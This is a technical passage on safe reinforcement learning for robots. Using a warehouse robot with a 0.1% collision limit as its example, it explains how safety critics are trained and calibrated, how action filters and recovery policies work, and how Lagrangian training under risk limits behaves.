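The first difficulty is that the critic has few collisions to learn from. If one trip in 1,000 ends in a collision, a critic that predicts zero for every trip has a mean squared error of only 0.001, while one that predicts the correct average, 0.1%, has an error of 0.000999. The loss is therefore almost the same whether the critic predicts no risk or a risk at the robot's limit. Collisions are even rarer among single steps, at about one in 200,000. If each training update uses 256 randomly chosen steps, about one update in 780 includes a collision.

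Luo and colleagues point out that an agent needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to learn to be safe, but it produces each example by behaving unsafely. They therefore trained the critic first on recorded data, mostly violations, from environments with different dynamics, and then adapted it with a data set 10 to 100 times smaller from the new environment. In simulation, this cut violations during later learning by up to half. An operator could likewise use crashes from a simulator or from older robots, if those robots collide for similar reasons.

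The recursion adds its own errors because each target contains another estimate, a practice called bootstrapping. Suppose every update leaves the estimate 0.001 percentage points too low. Over 200 steps without discounting, these errors can add up to 0.2 points, twice the operator's limit. A critic could then estimate zero risk for a policy that collides in one trip in 500.

The target also depends on which policy's next action it uses. If the designer uses the action recorded in the data, the critic learns the risk of continuing as the robot did when it collected that data. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that data from an early, random policy can make even a cautious action seem dangerous, because reckless actions followed it. They therefore trained the critic on recent runs in which it was already being used to screen actions.

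If the designer instead samples the next action from the current policy, the critic may have to evaluate actions that nobody has tried. The network outputs a risk estimate for any input, even a packing area that the robot has never entered, but the estimate may be wrong where there are no training data. Srinivasan and colleagues' guarantee of safe learning assumes that the pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up later, and that the critic is accurate on them. They made these assumptions for the theory but not for their experiments.

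Training the policy makes all of these errors more harmful. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 1%, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The estimates are correct on average, but the lowest of the ten will average about 0.23%. Picking the action with the lowest estimate mostly picks the largest underestimate. In general, for errors ε that average zero,

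$$E\big[\min_{a}\,(Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a)\big] \le \min_{a}\,Q(s,a)$$

If the recursion uses that minimum as a target, the error spreads to earlier states. A policy that maximises reward under a risk limit has a similar bias. Fast actions tend to bring more reward, and those that pass the limit include some whose risk the critic happens to underestimate.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in two standard algorithms. At several points in training, they compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low in the environments they tested. They conclude that this underestimation is a key reason such algorithms exceed their cost limits during training. In *Off-Policy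 Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) also name biased cost estimates as a cause of violations, along with exploration that ignores cost.

Underestimates in a safety critic do more harm than errors of the same size in a critic that predicts reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that errors in predicted reward are harmless as long as the actions are still ranked correctly. The value of a risk estimate must also be accurate, because the agent compares it with a fixed limit.

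Gao and colleagues' remedy was to store recent unsafe states and add an extra cost to any state that resembles them. This raises the critic's estimate around known dangers, and they reduce the extra cost when the critic starts to overestimate. In their experiments, the method substantially reduced violations at similar reward, but it cannot help with dangers the robot has not met yet.

### Overestimating on purpose

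A designer who cannot remove the errors can try to make them fall on the safe side. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, did this by adding a term to the loss:

$$\alpha\Big(E_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - E_{\text{policy}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

Both averages in the first term use states from the recorded data, but one uses the recorded actions and the other uses actions from the current policy. Minimising the loss lowers the risk estimates for the recorded actions and raises them for the actions the policy now tends to choose. These effects cancel where the policy still acts as it did in the data, so the method adds caution where the policy is moving away from what the robot has tried.

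For a critic that stores a separate value for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero shows that each update adds α(w − 1) to the target, where w is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability in the data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used α = 0.5, so an action that is 10% more likely under the policy than in the data has 5 percentage points added to its estimated risk, fifty times the warehouse limit. An action that has become less likely gets a lower estimate, so the critic overestimates risk only on average over the policy's actions. A neural network follows this formula loosely at best, and performance in the experiments was nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

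The paper also proves an upper bound on the new policy's probability of failure, which holds with high probability after each update:

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\Big)$$

Here χ is the risk limit, ζ is the sampling error from counting the old policy's failures, and Δ is the average overestimation. δ limits how far one update may move the policy, and ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. More overestimation lowers the bound, and larger policy changes raise it.

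The bound is hard to use at the experiments' settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The ε_C term equals 1,400 times ε_C, so without overestimation the bound exceeds 100% unless ε_C is below about 0.07%. To guarantee the limit in the worst case, the paper's condition requires Δ to be above 28, which is impossible for a critic whose outputs are capped at 1. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

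Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method in five simulated domains. In two, a point or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In two more, a robot arm had to push a block, without toppling it in one and without leaving a marked area in the other. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared their method with an unconstrained algorithm, a fixed penalty for failures, constrained policy optimization and a set of 20 ordinary critics. The paper plots the failure counts and reports a reduction of up to 50% against earlier methods, at comparable or better reward. Failures per episode fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Some failures remained even with the limit at zero, which the paper attributes mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

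The main comparison used a limit of 3%, or 15 failures in 500 episodes. At the warehouse's limit, 500 trips would produce an average of 0.5 collisions, so the critic would have almost nothing to learn from.

Later methods also deliberately overestimate risk, but in different ways. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the critic to assign at least a set minimum cost to unsafe and unfamiliar state-action pairs. Other methods train several critics and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a state-action pair is unfamiliar. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four estimates, so that one low estimate cannot make an action appear safe. Ju and colleagues use an average weighted towards the worst estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* adds a multiple of the critics' standard deviation to their mean and calls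 the result an upper confidence bound.

That name is misleading because the spread between critics has no known error rate, unlike a bound computed from a count of trips. The critics usually all learn from the same data. If those data include no collisions in the packing area, all four may give that area similarly low risk estimates, even if it is dangerous.

Overestimating risk also becomes a bigger problem as the limit shrinks. When the limit is 0.1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points is enough to rule out an action with almost no risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that if the critic overestimates too strongly, no action passes its check and the robot stops. They therefore capped the search for an acceptable action at 100 tries, after which the robot took the action with the lowest estimated risk.

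### Spreading a failure over the steps that led to it

When failures are scarce, an agent can also learn more from each one. Often the only record of a failure is that someone pressed the stop button, which marks the step at which the trip became unsafe but not the earlier mistake, such as entering the aisle too fast. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) spread the cost of the failure back over the preceding steps.

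One method first trains a network that reads a trip from its beginning and predicts, after each step, whether the trip will end unsafely. The new cost of a step is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.02, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.80, and the trip then ends in a collision. The first three steps cost 0.02, 0 and 0.48. The last step costs 0.30 plus a correction of 0.20, which brings the total to 1. If the trip had ended safely, the correction would have been −0.80 and the total 0.

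The correction makes each trip's total equal to its original label, even when the predictions are poor. Gelo and colleagues prove that the same policies therefore satisfy the limit as under the original labels, and the same policy is best. The proof uses undiscounted totals, so the equivalence no longer holds exactly when costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, for example, moving a cost from step 200 to step 100 raises its weight from 0.13 to 0.37.

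A critic trained on these costs estimates the cost still to be charged, which can differ from the remaining risk. In the example, only 0.50 remains to be charged at the fourth step, although the collision is about to happen. The expected cost from the start of the trip still equals the risk, so it can be used to set a limit on the whole policy. An action filter that compares each estimate with a risk limit would need a different critic.

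The tests used simulated highway driving and a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous region. For each task, Gelo and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes from policies that ignored safety. They cut every unsafe episode at its first violation. They then trained new policies on these recordings alone, using the redistributed costs, the original single label, costs from a classifier of dangerous steps, or no costs. For each method, they chose the policy with the fewest violations and ran it for 1,000 episodes.

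Redistribution reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, the critic trained on single labels assigned nearly zero cost to cars already dangerously close to others, while the redistributed costs rose gradually as a car approached traffic. Redistribution also kept its advantage better than the alternatives did when the stop labels were up to 15 steps off or when 20% of the trips had the wrong label. There was no statistically significant loss of reward, but with about five training runs per method, the test could have missed a sizeable loss.

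The behaviour that produced these recordings caused frequent collisions, whereas a warehouse robot that collided as often as its limit allows would have only about five collisions in 5,000 trips. The prediction network would have to learn the warning signs from those five. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the network learns which situations tend to precede a violation rather than which actions cause it. If the robot always slows down shortly before a collision, the network could attribute the collision to the braking.

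### Checking the estimates against outcomes

A critic is calibrated if the risks it predicts match observed frequencies. Of all the trips to which it assigns a 2% risk at the start, about 2% should end in a collision. A critic can be useful without being calibrated. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that many learned safety critics produce scores that separate safe states from unsafe ones but don't correspond to a probability. Such a score can be used to rank two actions, but not to check whether an action's risk is below a limit of 0.1%.

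To check calibration, the operator runs the policy, groups the critic's estimates into ranges and compares the average estimate in each range with the share of trips that ended in a collision. One common summary is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimate F and the outcome Y, which is 1 or 0. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues apply it at each step of an episode and split it into two parts:

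$$E[(F-Y)^2] = E[(F-\eta(F))^2] + E[\eta(F)\,(1-\eta(F))]$$

Here η(F) is how often the outcome actually occurs when the estimate is F. The first part measures calibration. The second is small when the estimates separate cases that end badly from cases that end well. Both parts matter because a critic that outputs 0.1% in every state is perfectly calibrated if the overall rate is 0.1%, but cannot help the robot choose between two aisles. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also show that the function with the lowest score is the policy's true value function. For collisions, this is the undiscounted solution of the safety critic's recursion.

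The check has to use the policy whose risk the critic estimates, and it covers only actions the robot carries out. If the robot refuses an action because of a high estimate, nobody learns whether the estimate was right. A thousand trips yield 200,000 estimates, but at most 1,000 independent outcomes to check them against.

The check has little power at low risks. Measuring the true frequency with a relative error of 10% takes 100 trips when the estimated risk is 50%, but 99,900 when it is 0.1%, as many as for the overall violation rate. Summary scores can hide large relative errors at low risks. If the critic estimates 0.01% where the true risk is 0.1%, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but its squared calibration error is less than one millionth. Estimating 50% where the true risk is 55% is a much smaller relative error, but it adds about 3,000 times as much to the score.

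Practical checks therefore tend to involve much higher risks. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training robots safely, uses 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task to set its risk thresholds, which are 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65 for its three tasks. Shifting both these and the uncertainty thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in every task. A sample like this is a reasonable way to find where danger becomes obvious, but collecting 50 failures from the warehouse robot at its limit would take about 50,000 trips, or 1,000 days.

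A sample that is half failures also inflates the critic's risk estimates. In ordinary operation there are 999 clean trips for every collision, so an estimate of 50% that is calibrated on the balanced sample corresponds to a risk of 0.1% in operation. The operator can convert one into the other if the failures in the sample resemble those in operation. Another common correction passes the critic's output through a smooth two-parameter curve fitted to observed outcomes. Nearly all the information about that curve comes from the range where failures are common, so its shape near 0.1% is an extrapolation.

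## Choosing, blocking or replacing actions by their estimated risk

Once an agent has estimated the risk of each action, an action filter can remove those whose risk exceeds a limit and leave the policy to choose among the rest. The filter can also hand control to a fallback policy, or change the proposed action just enough to make it acceptable. In each case, the result depends on which risk value the filter compares with the limit.

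### One choice under a 0.1% limit

Suppose the robot reaches the half-blocked aisle and can pass the pallet at any of three speeds. In this table, the value is the robot's expected reward over the rest of the trip, and the last column gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the risk.

| Speed | Value | Estimated risk | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Medium | 8 | 0.08% | 0.095% |
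| Slow | 5 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

If the robot compares the estimates with the operator's limit of 0.1%, all three speeds are allowed and it chooses the fast one, which has the highest value. If it compares the upper bounds instead, the fast speed is ruled out and it chooses the medium one. Using the bound gives up two points of value, unnecessarily if the true risk of driving fast is 0.05%. But if the true risk is 0.4%, using the estimate makes the robot take four times the permitted risk.

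The gap between an estimate and its bound depends on how much experience they are based on. If these bounds came from counts, 750 fast passes without a collision would give the 0.4% bound, and the critic's estimate of 0.05% would rest mainly on similar situations elsewhere. The figures for slow would roughly match one collision in 10,000 passes. The figures for medium would take about 94 collisions in 118,000 passes, so the robot would have had to collide many times to know that risk so precisely.

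Acting on the estimate is reasonable when collisions do little harm, as in a simulator, or when the operator has checked the critic against outcomes at risks near the limit. When people are in the aisle, acting on the bound is better, because the harm from one underestimate can far outweigh the reward lost to caution.

The bound can also keep the robot driving slowly indefinitely. If the robot never drives fast, it gathers no more data about driving fast, and the bound stays at 0.4%. Getting the bound below 0.1% would take about 2,245 more fast passes without a collision. If the true risk were 0.4%, the robot would have about nine collisions in that many passes. The operator can run these passes in a simulator or in an aisle closed to people, if the risk there resembles the risk in operation.

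Each bound also covers only one action in one situation. A trip of 200 steps with three options at each step involves 600 bounds. If each has a 5% chance of being too low, 30 of them will be too low on average. To be 95% confident in all 600 at once, the designer can allow each bound a 0.05/600 chance of being too low. The number of clean tries needed to show that an action's risk is at most 0.1% then rises from 2,995 to about 9,400. Few learned critics come with such bounds, and the filters below mostly compare a plain or deliberately pessimistic estimate with a threshold.

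### Removing actions above the limit

The simplest filter, called masking, sets the probability of every action above the limit to zero and scales up the others. Srinivasan and colleagues write the masked policy as

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where π is the original policy, Q is the safety critic and ε is the limit. Suppose the robot's policy picks fast with probability 60%, medium with 30% and slow with 10%. A filter that uses the upper bounds removes fast, and the other probabilities become 75% and 25%. Masking takes no account of value, so it works well only if the policy's remaining choices are sensible. A policy that has always driven fast in this aisle may never have learned how to drive slowly there.

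Steering and speed vary continuously, so a filter cannot list every possible action. Srinivasan and colleagues sampled candidate actions from the policy, dropped those whose estimated risk was above the limit and chose among the rest, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If no candidate passed, the agent took the one with the lowest estimated risk. In their experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

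Their 2020 paper also proves that masking keeps the discounted probability of failure within ε for every policy that appears during later training. The proof requires an accurate critic, complete training data and an environment that meets two conditions. An action's chance of leading directly to a failure must be either zero or greater than ε, and every safe state must offer an action that could lead to another safe state.

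The warehouse would not meet the condition on direct failures, because driving past a shelf might carry a 0.01% chance of contact at the next step, which is neither zero nor above the 0.1% limit. The condition also makes the problem much easier, because an accurate critic can then recognise nearly every action that might cause an immediate failure, and a filter that removes those actions prevents nearly all failures. In the warehouse, the risk over a whole trip can come from many small chances, none of which exceeds the limit.

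The proof assumes that some action always passes the check, but the condition on safe states does not guarantee this. For example, a robot about to hit a shelf may have a 1% chance of stopping in time. That satisfies the condition, even though the risk of every available action is far above the limit.

In the experiments, the default limit was 10%, a hundred times the warehouse operator's, and the default discount factor was 0.7. With that discount, a fall that is certain to happen seven steps ahead counts as a risk of only 8%, which is below the limit, so the filter reacts only to dangers within about six steps.

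The agents first practised an easier version of each task, in which failures were acceptable, and then learned a harder one with the filter on. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, about a third as often as an agent without a safety critic. Another agent had to cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits to reach a goal, and fell 1% of the time. A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it least often with the filter on, but did the task better without it, because the filter could be too cautious.

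As expected, agents with a lower limit acted more cautiously. When Srinivasan and colleagues added noise to the movements in the bridge task, agents with a limit of 5% took the long way around the pits, while agents with a limit of 20% went straight between them.

### Handing over to a fallback policy

With masking, a single policy must learn both to earn reward and to avoid risk. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) splits these tasks between two policies. The main policy learns only to earn reward, and the fallback policy learns only to lower the critic's risk estimate. The filter checks each action the main policy proposes. If the action's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the fallback policy acts instead.

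Switching complicates the main policy's training. Suppose the main policy proposes driving fast, the fallback policy brakes, and the robot delivers its load late. If the training data record only the braking, the main policy never learns what happens when it proposes driving fast, and may keep doing so. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore stored the proposed action with the result of the fallback policy's action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

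Both the critic and the fallback policy were first trained on recordings that included violations. For a task where a robot arm had to lift a red block without toppling the others, the recordings contained 20,000 steps, of which 363 were violations. About 1,000 steps were enough for good performance, but training without any recordings gave much worse results.

To compare methods, Thananjeyan and colleagues divided the number of successes during training by the number of violations, after adding one to each. They ran six simulated tasks ten times each. In three, a point had to avoid obstacles or walls. The others were a maze seen through a camera and two versions of the block task. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the best earlier method. The comparison included Srinivasan and colleagues' method, which combines masking with a penalty for violations.

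They also tested a real surgical robot, a research version, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images. Its ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the better of two alternatives, with three runs per method. This ratio can be used to compare methods, but it doesn't show whether any of them meets a limit on violations. The risk thresholds ranged from 5% to 35%, and the paper offers no formal guarantee.

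The most useful detail for a designer is whether the fallback policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the block task, it was in control for 95% to 98% of the violations. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation the fallback policy could not handle. When a second arm moved back and forth through the workspace, the share was only 27% to 55%. On the real robot it was zero, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time, and a better fallback policy would not have prevented those violations.

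A fallback policy therefore needs its own safety test in the situations where it takes over. If the warehouse filter hands over control in 2% of trips and 5% of those trips end in a collision, these collisions alone reach the operator's limit of 0.1% of trips. Showing that at most 1% of handovers end in a collision takes 299 handovers without one, or about 15,000 trips. Switching to a fallback makes most sense when a simple manoeuvre, such as braking, works in almost every dangerous situation and the alarm leaves enough time to carry it out.

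### Changing an action as little as possible

Braking hard is a large response if driving slightly slower would do. Ju and colleagues instead compute the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the predicted safety high enough. The prediction comes from their fixed-window critic for a simulated four-legged robot. With u₀ for the proposed action, m for the shortfall between the required and the predicted safety, and g for the gradient, which shows how the prediction changes as the action changes, the new action is

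$$u = u_0 + \frac{m}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\;g$$

If the prediction already meets the requirement, m is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Suppose instead that the warehouse robot proposes a speed of 2 metres per second, the prediction falls 0.1 short of the requirement, and each extra metre per second lowers the prediction by 0.2. If we leave out the term σ²/λ for now, the filter reduces the speed by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5 metres per second.

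The remaining term allows the filter to fall short of the requirement when the critics disagree. Ju and colleagues use five critics, and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. A larger λ reduces how far the filter can fall short. The term matters mainly where the action barely affects the prediction. If one metre per second changed the prediction by only 0.01, the filter without this term would need an impossible correction of 10 metres per second. With σ at 0.5 and the paper's λ of 1,000, the correction is about 3 metres per second. Disagreement therefore allows a larger shortfall at this stage, but it also lowers the pessimistic average used as the prediction.

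The requirement is much looser than a limit of 0.1%. At the listed settings, it allows predicted safety to fall at each step by half its distance from 50%, so safety can drop from 90% to 70%, then to 60%, then to 55%. The filter is meant to catch a robot that is losing its balance, and it does not guarantee that falls are rare.

Ju and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training under varied physics and with the same training plus a filter that looks only one step ahead. They disturbed the robot with noisy actions or sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. Their method had the highest success rates, and its advantage over ordinary training was greatest when disturbances were frequent. They ran all the tests in simulation and show the main results only as curves.

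They also varied how far ahead the critic looks. A window of 50 steps made the filter too cautious, and 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. However, they list a window of 5 steps in their settings, so it is unclear which window produced the main results. In a separate comparison on flat ground, their critic predicted falls an average of 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for SafeFall, an earlier predictor that triggers a fallback policy. Early warning matters more for this kind of filter because small corrections need time to take effect.

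Small changes work well for actions such as speed, where a slight reduction usually lowers the risk slightly, but poorly for choices between separate options. If the robot can pass a pallet on the left or the right, steering slightly less to the left may send it into the pallet. The calculation also assumes that the critic's output changes linearly near the proposed action, so it becomes less accurate as the correction grows.

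### When no action passes

When every available action fails the check, the right response depends on why. If the estimates are high, the robot is in danger and should take the action with the lowest estimated risk. If only the upper bounds are high, the situation is unfamiliar, and the robot often has time to slow down and ask for help. In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, the critic detected the danger before the violation, so they suggest calling a human supervisor where a good fallback policy is hard to learn.

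Stopping is not always the safest action. A forklift may hit a robot that halts in a crossing, so the critic has to estimate the risk of stopping as it does for any other action. The operator should also record each time the filter lets through an action that failed the check. Ju and colleagues' filter always returns an action, even one that falls short of the requirement, and the operator could not identify such actions from a log of executed actions alone.

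A good filter prevents many of these situations by acting earlier. Before the robot enters a narrow aisle, the filter can check whether the robot could still stop and back out. An accurate critic's risk estimate already reflects whether the robot could escape, unless the critic discounts future harm too heavily.

### A guarantee for each action

The average risk over an agent's choices can be within the limit even when one of its actions is far above it. Suppose the robot squeezes past an obstacle in 1% of its choices, with a 5% risk each time, and takes an action with a 0.05% risk in the other 99%. The average risk per choice is 0.0995%, just under the 0.1% limit, but squeezing past has fifty times the permitted risk.

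*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's prediction into a set of possible outcomes. Labelled cases that the model has not trained on determine how large the sets must be to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability.

In the warehouse, the unknown outcome might be whether a person is standing behind the pallet. Squeezing past is worth 10 if nobody is there and is a disaster if somebody is, while turning back is worth 5 either way. The robot picks the action whose worst outcome in the set is best, so it squeezes past only if no outcome in the set has a person behind the pallet.

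An ordinary conformal guarantee limits the share of wrong sets over all choices together. Zhu and colleagues require the limit to hold separately for each action:

$$P\big(u(a(X),Y)\ge\nu(X)\;\big|\;a(X)=a\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every action } a$$

Here X is what the robot observes, Y is the unknown outcome, a(X) is the action the robot picks and u is the value it receives. ν(X) is the rule's lower bound on u, and α is the maximum permitted probability that u falls below ν(X).

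Zhu and colleagues give each action its own threshold and fit all the thresholds together. Sorting past cases by action and calibrating each group separately would not be enough, because new prediction sets change which action the rule picks, and so change which cases belong in each group. They prove that the guarantee holds for every action if past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally probable.

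One of their tests used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible responses. With a permitted error of 5%, only their method met the requirement for every response. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of the test images, while the methods they compared it with never did. It also made fewer critical errors, but its guaranteed value was slightly lower than that of the best method whose guarantee held only on average. Its sets contained an average of 3.37 of the four diagnoses, compared with 3.25 for that method, so both usually ruled out little.

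A limit of 0.1% would require far more data, because a standard conformal method then needs at least 999 calibration cases before it can rule out any outcome. If each action needs its own 999 cases and the robot squeezes past in 1% of its choices, the operator must collect about 100,000 choices.

The theorem also covers single decisions, not whole trips. Successive choices during a trip are not exchangeable, because each action affects the next situation. A guarantee for squeezing past still averages over all the places where the robot does it, so it can fail in one dangerous aisle.

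### What filters cost in reward

Filters can reduce performance, which is a common objection to them. Masking did so in the cube task, and Ju and colleagues' filter did so when its critic predicted too far ahead. Filters can also help an agent learn, because failing less often gives it longer episodes to learn from. Srinivasan and colleagues' four-legged robot learned faster and more steadily with masking than without it.

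*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under strict conditions, a safety filter need not reduce an agent's long-run performance. The proof starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the agent safe forever, with certainty. A perfect filter replaces only the actions that could take the agent out of this set. The agent then treats the filter as part of its environment.

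They prove that the agent never fails during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of the same type converges in the filtered one, and that the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

The result holds because the filter doesn't change any action proposed by a policy that never leaves the safe set, and it makes any other policy act like a safe one. The behaviours available to the filtered agent are therefore exactly the safe ones. This also explains why relabelling mattered in *Recovery RL*. The main policy has to learn what happens when it proposes an action, whether or not the filter changes that action.

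Oh and colleagues tested filtered agents on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks. They report that these agents committed no violations during training and that their final performance was at least as good as that of unfiltered agents. They recommend training and deploying with the most permissive safe filter available.

The theorem requires a failure probability of exactly zero, which no amount of data can establish. A million trips without a collision give an upper bound of 0.0003%. Establishing zero requires a model of the robot and firm bounds on disturbances, such as a maximum push or a maximum braking distance. If a disturbance of any size is possible, however improbable, the safe set may be empty. In the example with three speeds, all the estimated risks are above zero, so a filter that applied this standard to the estimates would block every speed.

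If the risk limit is zero, the filter can judge each action by whether it keeps the agent in the safe set, regardless of how often the agent takes it. With a limit above zero, such as 0.1%, the frequency matters. Suppose one trip in ten meets a blocked aisle, where squeezing past has a 0.8% risk and avoids a long detour, and the other trips have a risk of 0.01%. Always squeezing past gives an overall risk of 0.089%, which meets the 0.1% limit for a trip measured from its start. A filter that applies 0.1% to every action blocks the manoeuvre, and the robot loses the time it would have saved. The operator may still want that filter, to protect people in the blocked aisle, but it loses reward in this case, and the theorem does not rule out that loss.

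## Training a policy under a limit on violations

A filter checks each action separately, but training can apply the limit to the whole trip by changing the policy until its overall risk is low enough. The training program must set how heavily risk counts against reward and adjust that weight as the policy changes.

### Raising the weight on reward

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm from 2005 approaches the limit from the safe side. It learns the expected reward V and the risk ρ separately, and looks for a policy that maximises

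$$\xi\,V - \rho$$

The weight ξ starts at zero, so reward has almost no influence and the agent first learns the safest policy it can find. If even that policy exceeds the risk limit, the limit cannot be met with the present set-up. Otherwise the program raises ξ a little, trains until the policy settles, and repeats this until the risk from one of the chosen starting states exceeds the limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried this in a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges. One goal was next to the error states and the other was in the far corner, and 21% of moves went in a wrong direction. The safest policy had an average value of 0.442. The policy that maximised reward alone reached 0.46, but its risk exceeded the 13% limit when it started from either of two squares. The algorithm stopped at a weight of ξ = 0.64, with an intermediate policy that met the limit from every square.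 This weight corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6 for an error, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

Their second test was a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. At each of 16 steps, the controller chooses the outflow, which should stay near 0.8 because the column works best at that rate. The inflow varies at random, and the level in the tank has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Geibel and Wysotzki compared their controllers with an analytical method from 2002 that assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better:

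| Controller | Risk limit 20% | Risk limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical method | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, follows a fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The learned controller did best when it could react to the level. In a harder version of the task, it also had to keep the concentrations of two substances within set ranges. The lowest risk it reached there was 6.2%, so it could not have met a limit of 5%, although Geibel and Wysotzki expected additional measurements, such as the inflow rates, to lower the risk.

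Each learned controller in the table was trained ten times, and each result was tested in 1,000 runs. At a limit of 10%, 1,000 runs are enough to measure the risk with a relative error of about 9%. At the warehouse's limit of 0.1%, they would produce one violation on average, and the program would have to use that count to decide whether to raise the weight again.

### A price that follows the violation rate

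Training until the policy settles at every weight takes a long time. Lagrangian methods adjust the balance while the policy is still learning, and they put the weight on risk instead of reward:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(\rho(\pi) - \delta\big)$$

Here δ is the risk limit and λ is the price on violations. The program changes the policy π to increase L. After each batch of trips, it also changes the price:

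$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat r - \delta)\big)$$

where r̂ is the violation rate in the batch and η sets the size of the change. The price rises when the rate is above the limit and falls when it is below. It cannot become negative, because a negative price would reward collisions.

Suppose again that the robot can take a fast route worth 10 points with a 2% risk of a violation, or a slow one worth 8 points with a 0.05% risk. The fast route is better as long as the penalty for a violation is below about 102.6 points. While the robot takes it, the violation rate is 1.9 percentage points above the 0.1% limit, so the penalty rises quickly. Once the robot switches to the slow route, the rate is only 0.05 percentage points below the limit, so the penalty falls 38 times more slowly than it rose, until the fast route is better again.

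Even without noise, training therefore alternates between the routes and spends about one batch in 39 on the fast one. The average risk over all batches is exactly 0.1%, but no single policy has that risk. If training stops during a fast batch, the operator receives a policy with twenty times the permitted risk. Neural networks usually change more gradually, but the problem is general. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical Lagrangian methods guarantee the limit only in the long run or on average, and allow violations during learning.

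A policy that took the fast route at random in one trip out of 39 would also meet the limit and earn 8.05 points instead of 8. Geibel and Wysotzki knew that the best policy under a constraint may need such randomness, but they searched only among policies that always act the same way in the same state, partly because those are more predictable.

### When most batches contain no collision

The program does not know the true risk, so it uses the collision rate in each batch to adjust the penalty for collisions. Suppose a batch has 200 trips and the robot's true risk is 0.2% per trip, twice the limit. The penalty should rise, but 67% of batches contain no collision, and the program lowers the penalty after each of them. Another 27% contain exactly one collision, which gives a measured rate of 0.5%, five times the limit.

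| Collisions in the batch | Probability | Observed rate | Change in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% | −0.001 η |
| 1 | 27% | 0.5% | +0.004 η |
| 2 or more | 6% | 1% or more | +0.009 η or more |

The average change is +0.001 η, which is correct for a robot 0.1 points above its limit. However, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 0.32 points, about three times that excess. The errors partly cancel as batches accumulate, but the accumulated excess only about equals the accumulated noise after ten batches. It takes 40 batches, or 8,000 trips, for the excess to reach twice the noise.

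The policy adapts to the collision penalty even when the penalty is wrong. If the robot is colliding at twice the allowed rate, there is still a 14% chance that the penalty falls five times in a row, and each fall leads the robot to drive faster. When collisions do appear, the penalty jumps. The policy needs several updates to become more careful, and if collisions continue in the meantime, the penalty rises further than necessary. The robot then becomes too cautious, most batches contain no collisions, and the penalty falls again. With a fixed policy these errors would average out, but here each one changes the behaviour that produces the next batch.

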